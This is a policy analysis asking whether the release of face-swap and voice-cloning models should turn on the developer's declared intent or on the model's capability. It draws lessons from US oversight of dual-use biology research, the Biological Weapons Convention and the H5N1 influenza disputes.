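# Declared intent or capability as the basis for releasing face-swap and voice-cloning models: lessons from the oversight of dual-use biology

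## Face-swap and voice-cloning systems, and what it means to classify them by intent

A face-swap system puts one person's face on another person's body in a photograph or video. A voice-cloning system produces speech in a particular person's voice, including words the person may never have spoken. Both are generative AI models, which learn from large collections of images or recordings and then produce new ones. People commonly call their output "deepfakes". The word dates from 2017, when it described videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors, according to *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Film studios, satirists, people with failing speech and fraudsters now use such systems too.

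Face-swap and voice-cloning models have both legitimate and deceptive uses, so it is hard to decide who should be able to obtain them. One proposal is to classify models by their intended purpose and restrict only those meant for deception. The rules for research on dangerous microbes, which can serve both medicine and weapons, offer a way to test this proposal. Much depends on whether anyone can check a stated purpose, and on whether the person who states it has any control over what happens next.

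### How a voice-cloning system works

The user supplies a short recording of the person whose voice the system should copy, and a text for the copy to speak. In the process that *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes, a network called a speaker encoder first turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a compact list of numbers that describes the voice. Engineers train these encoders on speaker verification, the task of telling whether two recordings come from the same person, so the numbers capture what stays constant in a voice when the words change. An acoustic model then uses the text and the embedding to predict the sound features of the new speech, for example as a spectrogram (a chart of the energy at each frequency over time). Finally, a vocoder converts those features into an audible waveform.

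The acoustic model has already learned from many speakers how text becomes speech, and the embedding steers it towards one of them. Older methods needed a large database of recordings for each voice, and the first neural systems still required extra training and a separately saved version of the model for every new speaker. With embeddings, a few seconds of audio is enough and the model stays unchanged. Some newer systems, such as VALL-E, achieve the same result differently. They break speech into discrete units, as a language model does with text, and continue from a short sample in the same voice.

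The user supplies the voice to be cloned, which complicates any attempt to classify these models. A developer can publish a cloning model without knowing whom it will imitate, and an inspector will not find out by examining the model.

Voice clones are worse when the sample is noisy or very short, and embeddings capture rhythm and emotion poorly. Even so, listeners often miss these flaws. In one set of listening tests that Sun and colleagues review, participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

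### How a face-swap system works

Face swapping takes the identity from a source image and everything else (pose, expression, lighting and background) from a target image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, write the source as *x*<sub>s</sub>, the target as *x*<sub>t</sub> and the result as *x*<sub>s→t</sub>.

The original deepfake technique used one encoder *E*, a network that compresses an image into a short description, and two decoders, which rebuild an image from such a description. During training, the encoder processed pictures of both people and learned the features that their faces share. Each decoder learned to rebuild only one of the two. To make a swap, the operator passed the target image through the encoder and then through the source person's decoder:

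*x*<sub>s→t</sub> = *D*<sub>s</sub>(*E*(*x*<sub>t</sub>))

The decoder had been trained on only one person's face, so it drew that face with the other person's pose and expression. But each new pair of people required new training.

Later systems don't need retraining for each new face, much as speaker embeddings removed the need to retrain for each new voice. In SimSwap, a face-recognition network reduces the source photograph to an identity vector. A second network encodes the target image, adjusts its internal features to fit the identity vector, and decodes the result into a picture. The most recent methods use diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the identity and the target image. Li and colleagues say these methods produce the most realistic results and preserve identity best so far.

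Researchers test how well face-swap systems carry over features such as identity and expression. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which presents a method that needs only a few pictures of a person, measures identity, expression, pose, lighting and realism separately. On one measure of identity, computed with the recognition network AdaFace, a version working at 512 pixels scored 0.586, compared with 0.656 for a genuine photograph of the same person and 0.446 for an earlier method, Face-Adapter. Face-Adapter did better on one measure of realism (0.811 against 0.750) and worse on the other (4.09 against 4.50). A visual-effects studio and an impersonator would both want high scores on all of these measures, so a benchmark can show how good a likeness is but not what it is for.

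### One model, many uses

Face-swap and voice-cloning systems already have significant legitimate uses. Ofcom lists post-production for film and television, satire, and synthetic speech for people who have lost their voices to diseases such as ALS. It also cites "les bleues", a video that used face swapping to expose misconceptions about women's football. Sun and colleagues add dubbing, games and virtual assistants.

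People who use speech aids can have personal reasons for cloning or altering their voice. For *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self*, Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues (2026) worked with 27 people, nearly all of them deaf or hard of hearing, on the design of text-to-speech tools. They write that some deaf people may want a faithful clone of their own voice because speaking exhausts them, while others may want a version with less of a deaf accent so that more listeners understand it. The second group would be deliberately using a voice that differs from their own, but it would be odd to call that deception.

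Ofcom sorts the harmful uses into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform. In 2019 criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained $243,000 from a UK energy company. A finance worker at a multinational firm later transferred £20 million after a deepfake video call. During the 2024 US primaries, voters received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice. None of this required special software. A stranger could impersonate a patient on a call to her bank by following the same steps used to restore her voice.

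The best-measured harm comes from sexual images. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. The estimate comes from nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17, so it is more reliable than counts of videos on known websites. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes a survey, led by RMIT University, of more than 7,200 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. In that survey, 7% reported experiencing such abuse since turning 18, a figure that includes threats to release an image.

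Fraud is harder to measure. PPC Land reported that the FBI attributed $893 million of losses in 2025 to schemes that referred to AI, across 22,364 complaints. That is about 4% of all the losses in the FBI's count of internet crime. The figure covers AI of every kind, so the share from cloned voices and swapped faces must be smaller by an unknown amount.

### The release choices

A developer can withhold a finished model. It then neither harms nor helps anyone outside the company, unless someone steals it or builds an equivalent.

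A hosted service keeps the model on the company's servers. Users send in a recording or a photograph and receive the result. The company can require evidence of consent before it runs a request, keep a log, block certain outputs and close accounts. Commercial voice-cloning companies such as ElevenLabs work this way, though having these controls does not mean they use them well.

A developer that limits access to approved applicants must also decide whom to admit, so it asks who they are and what they plan to do. If those admitted use the model through the developer's servers, the developer keeps the controls of a hosted service, but if they receive a copy, it relies mostly on a contract to control later use.

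In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then run the model on a private machine, alter it, remove its filters and pass it on. Independent researchers and small studios benefit greatly from this. But the developer can no longer check, log or cut off use, and cannot recall the copies.

The difference matters because remedies applied after the harm have a poor record. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically on deepfakes. Shultz blames weak enforcement, and also argues that removing content cannot address harm that arises when people create the deepfakes, often with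 tools they have downloaded to their own machines. If so, the decision to release a model matters more than removing content afterwards. Ofcom's similar advice is based on risk rather than purpose. It urges developers to delay releasing models whose risks they have not sufficiently mitigated, and model hosts to gate or remove such models.

### Sorting by purpose

Classifying face-swap and voice-cloning models by intent would make their release depend on whether their stated purpose is deceptive. One version, gating, would restrict a model only if its stated purpose is deceptive, while the other, exemption, would restrict every model except those with a stated non-deceptive purpose. If a developer states no purpose, the model is therefore unrestricted under gating but restricted under exemption. Gating also catches only developers who admit to deception, which few deceivers will do, while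 exemption gives every developer a reason to claim a harmless purpose.

Deceptive use here means using synthetic media to make someone believe something false, such as that a real person said the words in a clip. Discussions of purpose tend to conflate several facts about a model that require different evidence.

Declared intent is the purpose a developer, company or user states, before anyone has checked it. An example is the phrase "for film dubbing" on a voice model's web page.

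Inferred purpose is what an outsider concludes from a product's design, marketing, pricing and actual use. Shultz describes newsfeed-like pages that combine parliamentarians' biographies and ordinary photographs with direct links to "nudifier" apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. An observer can infer the purpose of such a page without a statement from its operators.

Capability is what a model can do, regardless of who runs it or why. A system that can copy a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio can do so for a dubbing studio or a fraudster, and a tester can confirm this capability in an afternoon.

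Consent must come from the person whose face or voice the system copies. An ALS patient who records her own voice for later use has consented. An employer who clones a narrator's voice without asking lacks his consent, even if every recording is labeled as synthetic.

Deception and lack of consent can each occur without the other. An executive might agree to a clone of her own voice and then let investors believe that they are hearing her live. Lack of consent without deception is far more common. Ofcom acknowledges that a sexual deepfake of a political candidate can damage her reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy even when the audience knows that it is false. Research on public attitudes also treats the two questions separately. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) presented 7,231 people with short fictional cases to explore concerns about consent, alongside the identity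 of the person depicted and how the image was used.

This is a serious difficulty for the proposal even if developers are honest. The developer of a nudifier app could truthfully declare that its pictures are fantasies and that nobody is supposed to take them for real. An exemption for non-deceptive purposes would then cover the app. Without a separate rule about consent, a rule based on deception leaves out much of the abuse that UNICEF and the RMIT researchers counted.

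### Who declares, and who acts

In the life sciences, such work is called dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning research that one can reasonably expect to yield results that somebody could misapply, with little or no change, to cause serious harm. Suppose a team identifies the mutations that would help an animal virus spread between people. Health agencies could use the list to watch for dangerous strains, and an attacker could use it to make one. Funders and research institutions therefore review some projects before the work begins, under official definitions that have changed over the years. The reviewers rely heavily on what the scientists report about their aims, methods and expected results.

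In a laboratory, the scientist who declares the intent of an experiment to a committee usually also runs it, in a building that the institution controls and with money that the funder can stop. The committee knows who made the declaration, and if it is true, it gives some guide to what the scientist will do. But the declaration does not cover people who read the published results, and much of the worry about dual-use research concerns those readers.

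With a published model, that exception becomes the normal case. Three parties may declare a purpose, and each knows different things. The developer knows the training data, the design and the intended market, but can only guess who will use the model. A hosting company that runs the model as a service can examine the requests that come in. One that only offers files uploaded by others has the uploader's description and a download count, and cannot observe what happens on the downloader's machine. Only the user knows what a particular clip is for, and a user who plans to deceive has the strongest motive to misstate it.

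Some commercial services already ask users for declarations, but very limited ones. In a July 2026 complaint to US regulators, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged that Speechify, a voice-cloning platform, lets people clone a voice from seconds of audio and relies on little more than a checkbox that users tick to state that the speaker has consented. Even if every user ticked such a box honestly, the company would still not know what they meant to do with the voice.

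Even an honest declaration from the developer does not show how other people will use the model. A small company might build a voice model for dubbing and truthfully say so. A repository hosts the files and repeats the description. Someone then downloads them and phones a pensioner in her grandson's voice, asking for bail money. Both declarations were true, and neither came from the caller. A hosted service could at least have asked the caller what the voice was for, but nobody asks that of someone running a downloaded copy.

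## What the dual-use biology rules sort by

From 2004 to 2026, the central test in the written US rules for overseeing risky biology has been what results experts can reasonably expect from the work, whatever the scientist's reasons for doing it. The rules therefore don't provide a precedent for sorting voice and face models by stated purpose. The term "dual use" encourages the belief that they do, because it suggests a good use and a bad one that a reviewer can tell apart.

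The rules for dual-use biology could hardly use purpose as their central test, because they presume a legitimate one. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) defines dual-use research as research "conducted for legitimate purposes" that people could also use for harmful ones. The charter of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, had used a similar phrase since 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. Secretly building a weapon falls outside these definitions and is a matter for criminal law. Everyone who comes before a review committee has a legitimate purpose, at least on paper, so reviewers need another way to identify worrying experiments.

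### Expected results as the test

In 2004, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made the first influential attempt to sort dual-use biology research. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report, named seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change the range of hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or enable its use as a weapon. The committee explained the last class by physical results, such as making a pathogen more stable in the environment, although it sounds like a question about motive.

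The National Academies committee looked at results because a description of the laboratory work won't reveal whether a scientist wants to understand disease or help a hostile government create new biological weapons. The committee wrote that both purposes use the same techniques, and that many methods for making weakened live vaccines also have offensive applications. It wanted knowledgeable scientists to review experiments in the seven classes before they began, and to weigh the potential for offensive use against the expected benefits in each case. It did not want to ban any class outright.

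In 2007 the biosecurity board regrouped the experiments into seven categories, which the government adopted with small changes in its *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). The new categories combine the Fink list's entries on drug resistance and escape from detection, and replace weaponization with stability and ease of dissemination. They also add making a host population more susceptible and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

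Under the 2012 policy, agencies applied the DURC label only to projects that met three conditions. The project had to involve one of 15 named agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic avian influenza virus. It had to be work that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of the seven effects. And the agency had to judge that the work could be directly misused, with broad potential consequences. In 2014 the government gave universities and other institutions a role in the scheme. The scientist made a first assessment, and a committee of at least five people reviewed it. According to the 2014 policy, work that receives the label often contributes to diagnosis, treatment and disease surveillance, and nobody should see the label as "a negative categorization".

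Separate rules for pandemic pathogens followed a 2014 pause in federal funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set them out in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). The guidance defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Such a pathogen is "enhanced" if it results from someone increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, and agencies should give extra review to any project they expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put this into practice with its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017).

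The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two sets of rules. Category 1, DURC, covers projects that use an agent from a much longer list, that experts can expect to produce at least one of nine outcomes (such as greater virulence or a wider host range), and whose results others could misapply with little or no modification. Category 2 covers pandemic pathogens and has no list of agents. It includes work that would probably make any pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, to a degree that could seriously threaten public health. It also includes work with eradicated or extinct pandemic pathogens such as smallpox. Projects in both categories need the funding agency's approval, and Category 2 projects also go to a department-wide review panel.

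The 2024 policy also defined "reasonably anticipated". People with relevant expertise must expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident of it, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. This forecast depends on the organism and the method, so two laboratories that submit the same protocol should get the same answer, even if one hopes to make a vaccine and the other is merely curious.

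### The 2026 policy: a ban, a review and no list of agents

On May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy's effective date, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, as the health department's preparedness office notes in ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Its main category is dangerous gain-of-function research. Work on a biological agent belongs there if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

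1. enhancing the agent's harmful consequences, which includes creating mirror organisms (life built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules);
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response, or the effectiveness of an immunization, against the agent;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
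5. altering its host range or its tropism, meaning the tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Nearly all of this resembles the 2012 categories, but the consequences are new. The federal government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. It may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could result in one of the seven outcomes, after a single independent review body has checked that the project does not meet the definition of the banned category. The required mitigation plan must change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, so a laboratory can't simply promise to do the dangerous experiment carefully. Under the 2024 policy, by contrast, officials could approve even a Category 2 experiment if they found that its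 potential benefits justified its potential risks.

Whether research is banned or reviewed is a matter of degree. The 2026 policy defines "potential" with the 2024 language about a non-trivial likelihood, but it does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that determines whether work may be funded at all. The permitted tier is still partly theoretical, because an earlier suspension of federal funding for such research stays in force until agencies issue guidance and set up the review.

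The drafters describe the policy as a shift from lists to risk, and they did remove the list of agents. A biological agent is now any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can cause death, disease or certain other damage, so a scientist can no longer avoid review because a microbe is not listed. The policy still lists outcomes, and that list, together with the requirement of serious consequences, now mostly determines which projects are reviewed. This makes the rules less certain. Under the 2012 rules, an administrator without scientific training could at least check whether a project used one of 15 agents, but deciding whether it poses a "substantial risk" of significant harm to society requires experts, who disagree with one another.

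One part of the policy depends on who does the research and where, regardless of its results or the researchers' reasons. The government will not fund life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. Officials apply this rule by checking names and affiliations. It amounts to a judgment about whom to trust, which is easier to administer than a judgment about intent.

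The policy offers little guidance on regulating software. It exempts purely computational research from its prohibition, including developing models and using them to design novel biological agents, unless the research involves an entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent designed this way. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. The 2024 policy went slightly further, with voluntary guidance encouraging institutions to oversee computational work that could lead to models directly enabling the design of a dangerous pathogen. Neither policy gives US officials a binding rule for the public release of a model, so the biology rules are a precedent for how to define a risk but a poor one for how to handle a finished model. They also apply mainly to laboratories that take federal money, which most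 developers of voice and face models do not.

### Where purpose enters

The plainest reference to a scientist's reasons was in one of the seven older categories. Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, work that disrupted immunity or the effectiveness of an immunization counted only if it did so "without clinical or agricultural justification" (the 2014 text has "and/or"). A good medical reason could keep an experiment out of that category, though not out of the other six. The researcher needed a justification that a committee could examine on its medical merits, not just a statement of good intentions. HHS kept the "justification" wording in 2017, in a list of experiments that deserved extra care, but the corresponding outcomes of 2024 and 2026 omit it.

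In 2017, OSTP gave surveillance and vaccine work a broader exemption. Under its guidance, a pandemic pathogen does not count as "enhanced" if scientists modify its transmissibility or virulence during surveillance or while developing and producing vaccines, for example by generating high-growth strains. This is as close as the US rules have come to sorting by purpose, because two laboratories could hold identical viruses and only one would need the extra review. The exemption also gives researchers an incentive to present their work as vaccine development.

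The 2024 policy kept the special treatment of surveillance and vaccine research but based it on what the experiments usually produce rather than on the researchers' purpose. Such work usually falls outside Category 2 because it does not typically produce an enhanced pathogen. For surveillance, this applies only if nobody modifies the pathogen to make it more transmissible or virulent in humans. Researchers must also watch for unexpected results that would bring the work back into scope. The 2026 policy drops this treatment and gives only a general assurance that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures.

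Purpose matters most when officials weigh benefits against risks, usually after they have classified the work. HHS reviewers in 2017 applied eight criteria, and the 2024 policy contains a similar set for Category 2. Under both, the potential benefits to society must justify the risks, and there must be no equally effective and less risky way to answer the same question. The benefit is what other people would gain if the work succeeded, which a skeptical reviewer can estimate without trusting the scientist's account of what they want to achieve. The criterion about alternatives is more useful because it lets a reviewer test the stated purpose. If a team says it needs a more transmissible virus to design a vaccine, the reviewer can ask whether a harmless virus would do. A reviewer could similarly ask a company that says its voice model is for film dubbing why the model needs to copy a stranger's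 voice from a few seconds of audio.

In the 2026 policy, part of the weighing of benefit against harm has moved into the definition. According to a note on the phrase about negative societal consequences, some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and one should weigh this potential benefit against the potential harm. The note does not specify what happens if the benefit is greater. It could mean that the project then falls outside the definition and escapes the ban, or it could only be a reminder to reviewers to be thorough. The first reading would give a declared vaccine purpose more influence over classification than it had in 2024, even though the policy's title refers to stopping high-risk research.

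Both recent policies also provide for emergencies. Under the 2024 policy, a cabinet secretary could waive oversight of research on a particular agent for 180 days at a time if an emergency urgently required it. Under the 2026 policy, agency heads may only request a faster review, either for work made necessary by a declared emergency or for work critical to national security. The reason for doing the research matters in these cases, but a senior official vouches for it instead of the scientist seeking funding.

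The word "seeks" brings back intent, but only in a narrow sense. It refers to the technical result a team is trying to get, not why the team wants it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist who both try to make a virus more transmissible are both seeking the fourth outcome on the list. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered work that "aims to produce" a listed effect. The 2024 drafters dropped that criterion and relied on what the research would foreseeably yield or did yield, and the 2026 drafters restored it.

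Because of the word "seeks", declared intent can also count against a project but can never clear one. A team that tries for a listed outcome can fall under the ban even if it has little hope of success, when its work would not meet either of the other two criteria, achieving the outcome or running a substantial risk of it. A team that disclaims any such aim is still covered if its work carries that substantial risk. Applied to face and voice models, the same structure would restrict a system whose developer admits that it is for impersonation, and would judge every other system by what it can do.

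### A treaty that does turn on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Under Article I, member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under this rule, which lawyers and diplomats call the general purpose clause, the same vial of anthrax bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant.

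A test of this kind suits states. The government that makes the promise also controls, or can regulate, the laboratories on its territory, so its declaration covers their conduct. The promise is continuing and applies to everything the government holds, without requiring an official to approve individual experiments. Over years, a weapons program leaves evidence that a single protocol does not, such as production plants, delivery equipment and stocks far larger than any vaccine maker could use. Article I's reference to quantities directs attention to that evidence. Because the clause names no microbes, it also covers agents that nobody had imagined in 1972.

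States also have ways to press each other that a grant committee lacks. Article V commits them to consult and cooperate over problems with the treaty, according to the UN brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). They also have intelligence services and can penalize a government they believe is lying.

The treaty's members may still be unable to verify purpose reliably. The Soviet Union was an original signatory, yet from 1972 until at least 1992 it ran Biopreparat, a secret weapons program whose civilian cover was a false declaration of intent. The National Academies committee reported that by the early 1990s more than 60,000 people worked in the wider Soviet effort, which had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax spores.

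Diplomats later tried to add inspections to the treaty. Their draft provided for visits to randomly selected facilities, to check the accuracy of declarations, and for short-notice investigations of suspicious sites. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected it after a review found 37 serious problems. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* lists the American objections, including that the scheme would fail to catch violators and would create a false sense of security. Other delegations thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance. The effort collapsed, and the treaty still has no routine inspections. Its purpose test gives governments a standard for condemning a weapons program once evidence emerges, but does little to help them find that evidence.

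### One influenza experiment under five rules

Suppose a team plans to alter a highly pathogenic bird flu virus so that it spreads more easily among mammals. Virologists who read the plan see a real chance that the altered virus would also spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. In one version of the proposal, the team explains that the results would help design a vaccine. In the other, the team gives no reason for the work, but the methods and expected results are the same.

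| Rule | Vaccine purpose stated | No purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | DURC, if others could directly misapply the results | The same |
| OSTP guidance, 2017 | Arguably exempt as vaccine development | Extra review |
| 2024 policy | Category 2 | Category 2 |
| 2026 policy | Banned from federal funding, unless the weighing of benefits takes it out of the definition | Banned from federal funding |
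| Biological Weapons Convention | Lawful, if the type and quantity fit the purpose | Lawful if a peaceful justification exists, stated or not |

The experiment meets the first two conditions of the 2012 policy in both versions, because the virus is on the list of 15 agents and the aim is greater transmissibility. The clause about clinical justification doesn't change this, because it applied only to the category on immunity. A vaccine purpose would help the team later, when the agency weighed risks against benefits and decided whether to fund the work, ask for changes or refuse.

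The 2017 guidance is the only US text of the five under which the classification could clearly change. Whether it would depends on how broadly an agency reads "activities associated with developing and producing vaccines". Growing a strain for a vaccine plainly qualifies. A transmission experiment that might one day inform a vaccine is a doubtful case, though a determined applicant would surely argue that it qualifies. Even with the exemption, the team would still have faced the ordinary DURC review, which continued alongside the pandemic rules.

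Under the 2024 policy, vaccine research is usually outside Category 2 because it does not usually create enhanced pathogens. This experiment probably would, so both versions go to the department's reviewers, where only the vaccine team has a stated purpose to support its case.

In 2026 the experiment falls under "seeks" because the team is trying to make the virus more transmissible. If it could also do serious harm to society, as the virologists believe, the silent version is banned. The vaccine version is banned too, unless reviewers decide that the note on countermeasures removes it from the definition. If the team instead altered the virus for an unrelated reason, and greater spread were an unlikely but real side effect, the project would move to the tier that the review body may clear. The classification would change because of the team's immediate aim, not because of a vaccine purpose.

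A secret plan to build a weapon would change the answer only under the treaty. A state that ran the experiment for that purpose would breach Article I, even though another state could lawfully use the same virus and protocol for public health. The US classifications in the table would not change, because reviewers would see the same paperwork.

The example of a grant application with no stated purpose is a little artificial, since a funder would hardly consider one. Biology reviewers almost always see a stated purpose and still do not classify the work by it. A person can upload a voice model without any explanation, so a scheme based on declared intent would have to handle missing statements of purpose far more often than these reviewers do.

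### What the wording leaves open

The wording of dual-use biology rules shows that, since 2012, a benign purpose has helped scientists win approval but has seldom kept an experiment out of review. The common belief that the rules sort research by intent is therefore mostly wrong. Someone who lies about motive gains little when an experiment is classified.

An applicant could still lie about the expected results. Under the 2014, 2024 and 2026 policies, the scientist proposing an experiment makes the first assessment of whether it is likely to produce a listed outcome. A committee can check that forecast against the biology, which it can't do with a motive, but it works from a protocol the applicant wrote. The text of the policies doesn't show how often applicants understate the risk, how often reviewers notice, or how high a probability has to be before a committee calls it "substantial".

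## How review by declaration has worked in biology

The two best-known disputes over dual-use research were both about influenza studies that the scientists justified on public-health grounds. People argued about whether that reason justified making the virus at all, and about who should have decided beforehand. Critics did not suspect the scientists of wanting a weapon.

### Two disputes over influenza

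In October 2005 a team led by Terrence Tumpey of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in *Science* that it had rebuilt the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Another group had worked out its genetic sequence from preserved tissue and from a victim buried in Alaskan permafrost. Tumpey's team made live virus from the sequence and tested it in mice, chicken embryos and human lung cells to find out why it had been so lethal.

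Shortly before publication, the health department asked the new federal biosecurity board to look at the work. The board voted unanimously for publication but asked the authors to add that the research was important for public health and had been done safely, which they did. By then the virus existed and the experiments were over, so the added passage could reassure readers but not guide any decision about the research. The statement may well have been sincere, since Tumpey worked for a public health agency. But a stated purpose may not show what the authors had in mind, because a committee may have asked for it. The main objection, that the virus might escape from a laboratory, had nothing to do with the authors' aims.

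The dispute over H5N1 bird flu lasted longer and changed the rules. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The researchers said they wanted to learn whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and which mutations health agencies should watch for.

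In December 2011 the biosecurity board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The next month, leading influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in such work, which lasted about a year. In March 2012, after considering revised manuscripts and new information, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both papers in full by the end of June.

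The stated purpose was the same at both votes, but the board had changed its assessment of the results. It now thought that the data would not immediately help an attacker and might help surveillance. Fouchier's revised paper also made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Many critics still thought the experiments unnecessary. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) recounts the argument of the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that safer methods, such as work on less hazardous organisms, could deliver many of the same benefits. Virologists reply that such substitutes often fail to show how infectious or persistent the real virus is. Experts can debate this from the protocol without knowing Fouchier's private aims.

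The government issued its first DURC policy on March 29, 2012, while the board was re-examining the two papers, and ordered a review of current life sciences projects. *U.S. Issues New DURC Oversight Rules* (2012), a blog post from that day, treated the papers as a symptom and the oversight and funding of future research as the bigger issue. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, according to *High-Risk Research* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted its framework for reviewing research on pandemic pathogens.

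### Four referrals

Funding agencies referred four projects to the department-wide review panel while the 2017 framework was active. ASPR, the department's preparedness office, lists the outcomes on its *Research Reviews* web page.

| Project | Referred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu viruses | 2018 | Funded with changes |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Funded with changes |
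| Network of influenza research centers | 2019 | Funded without the enhanced-pathogen work |
| Undisclosed | 2024 | Not funded |

The two projects from 2018 had won funding in 2013, and NIH had redirected their money to safer experiments during the pause. The panel decided that no safer method could answer their research questions as well. It also recommended changes to raise the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIH made those changes conditions of the awards.

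The panel therefore did more than approve what it received, although four cases are too few to show how strict it was. Accounts of its decision on the 2019 project also differ. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel had found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it once the researchers had switched to other methods. According to ASPR, the panel judged the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. HHS does not release proposals for work it declines to fund, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

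Much less is public about the 2012 and 2014 policies. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) gives a rough figure from NIH officials, who said that NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed agents and toxins from December 2017 to June 2024. Many projects run for several years, so adding the annual figures would count some more than once. Agencies must tell the White House twice a year how many of their projects count as DURC and what safeguards apply, but HHS does not publish those numbers. There is also no public count of the projects that university committees reviewed, altered or stopped under the 2014 policy.

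Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that their agency had not turned down any pathogen research because of its risks. This could mean that the proposals were safe, that scientists dropped risky ideas before applying, or that the reviewers were lenient. The program that licenses laboratories to hold dangerous agents is more open. It publishes how many restricted experiments it reviews, approves and denies each year.

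The 2024 policy has no track record because the executive order of May 2025 stopped it before it took effect. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear at the time whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 rules would have covered.

There is also no published count of the projects that avoided the panel through the 2017 exemption for surveillance and vaccine work. That count would be especially useful for judging rules based on purpose. In 2023 the biosecurity board advised the government to remove the blanket exemption and judge this research by its expected results, like any other.

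### The projects nobody refers

The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and officials disagreed about how clear the test for referral was. The test covered work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen. HHS and CDC officials acknowledged to GAO that the phrase was open to subjective interpretation, and one expert told GAO that some readers could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials called the criteria well defined, yet the NIH institute that made the first three referrals had advised its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer a project if in doubt.

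Grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses, show how NIH handled research that it did not send to the panel. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, an audit by the health department's inspector general, covered three awards worth about $8 million. EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million of that to eight other organizations, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the research was not reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, so it did not refer it for review. Instead, it added a special condition to the awards but gave limited guidance on how to comply.

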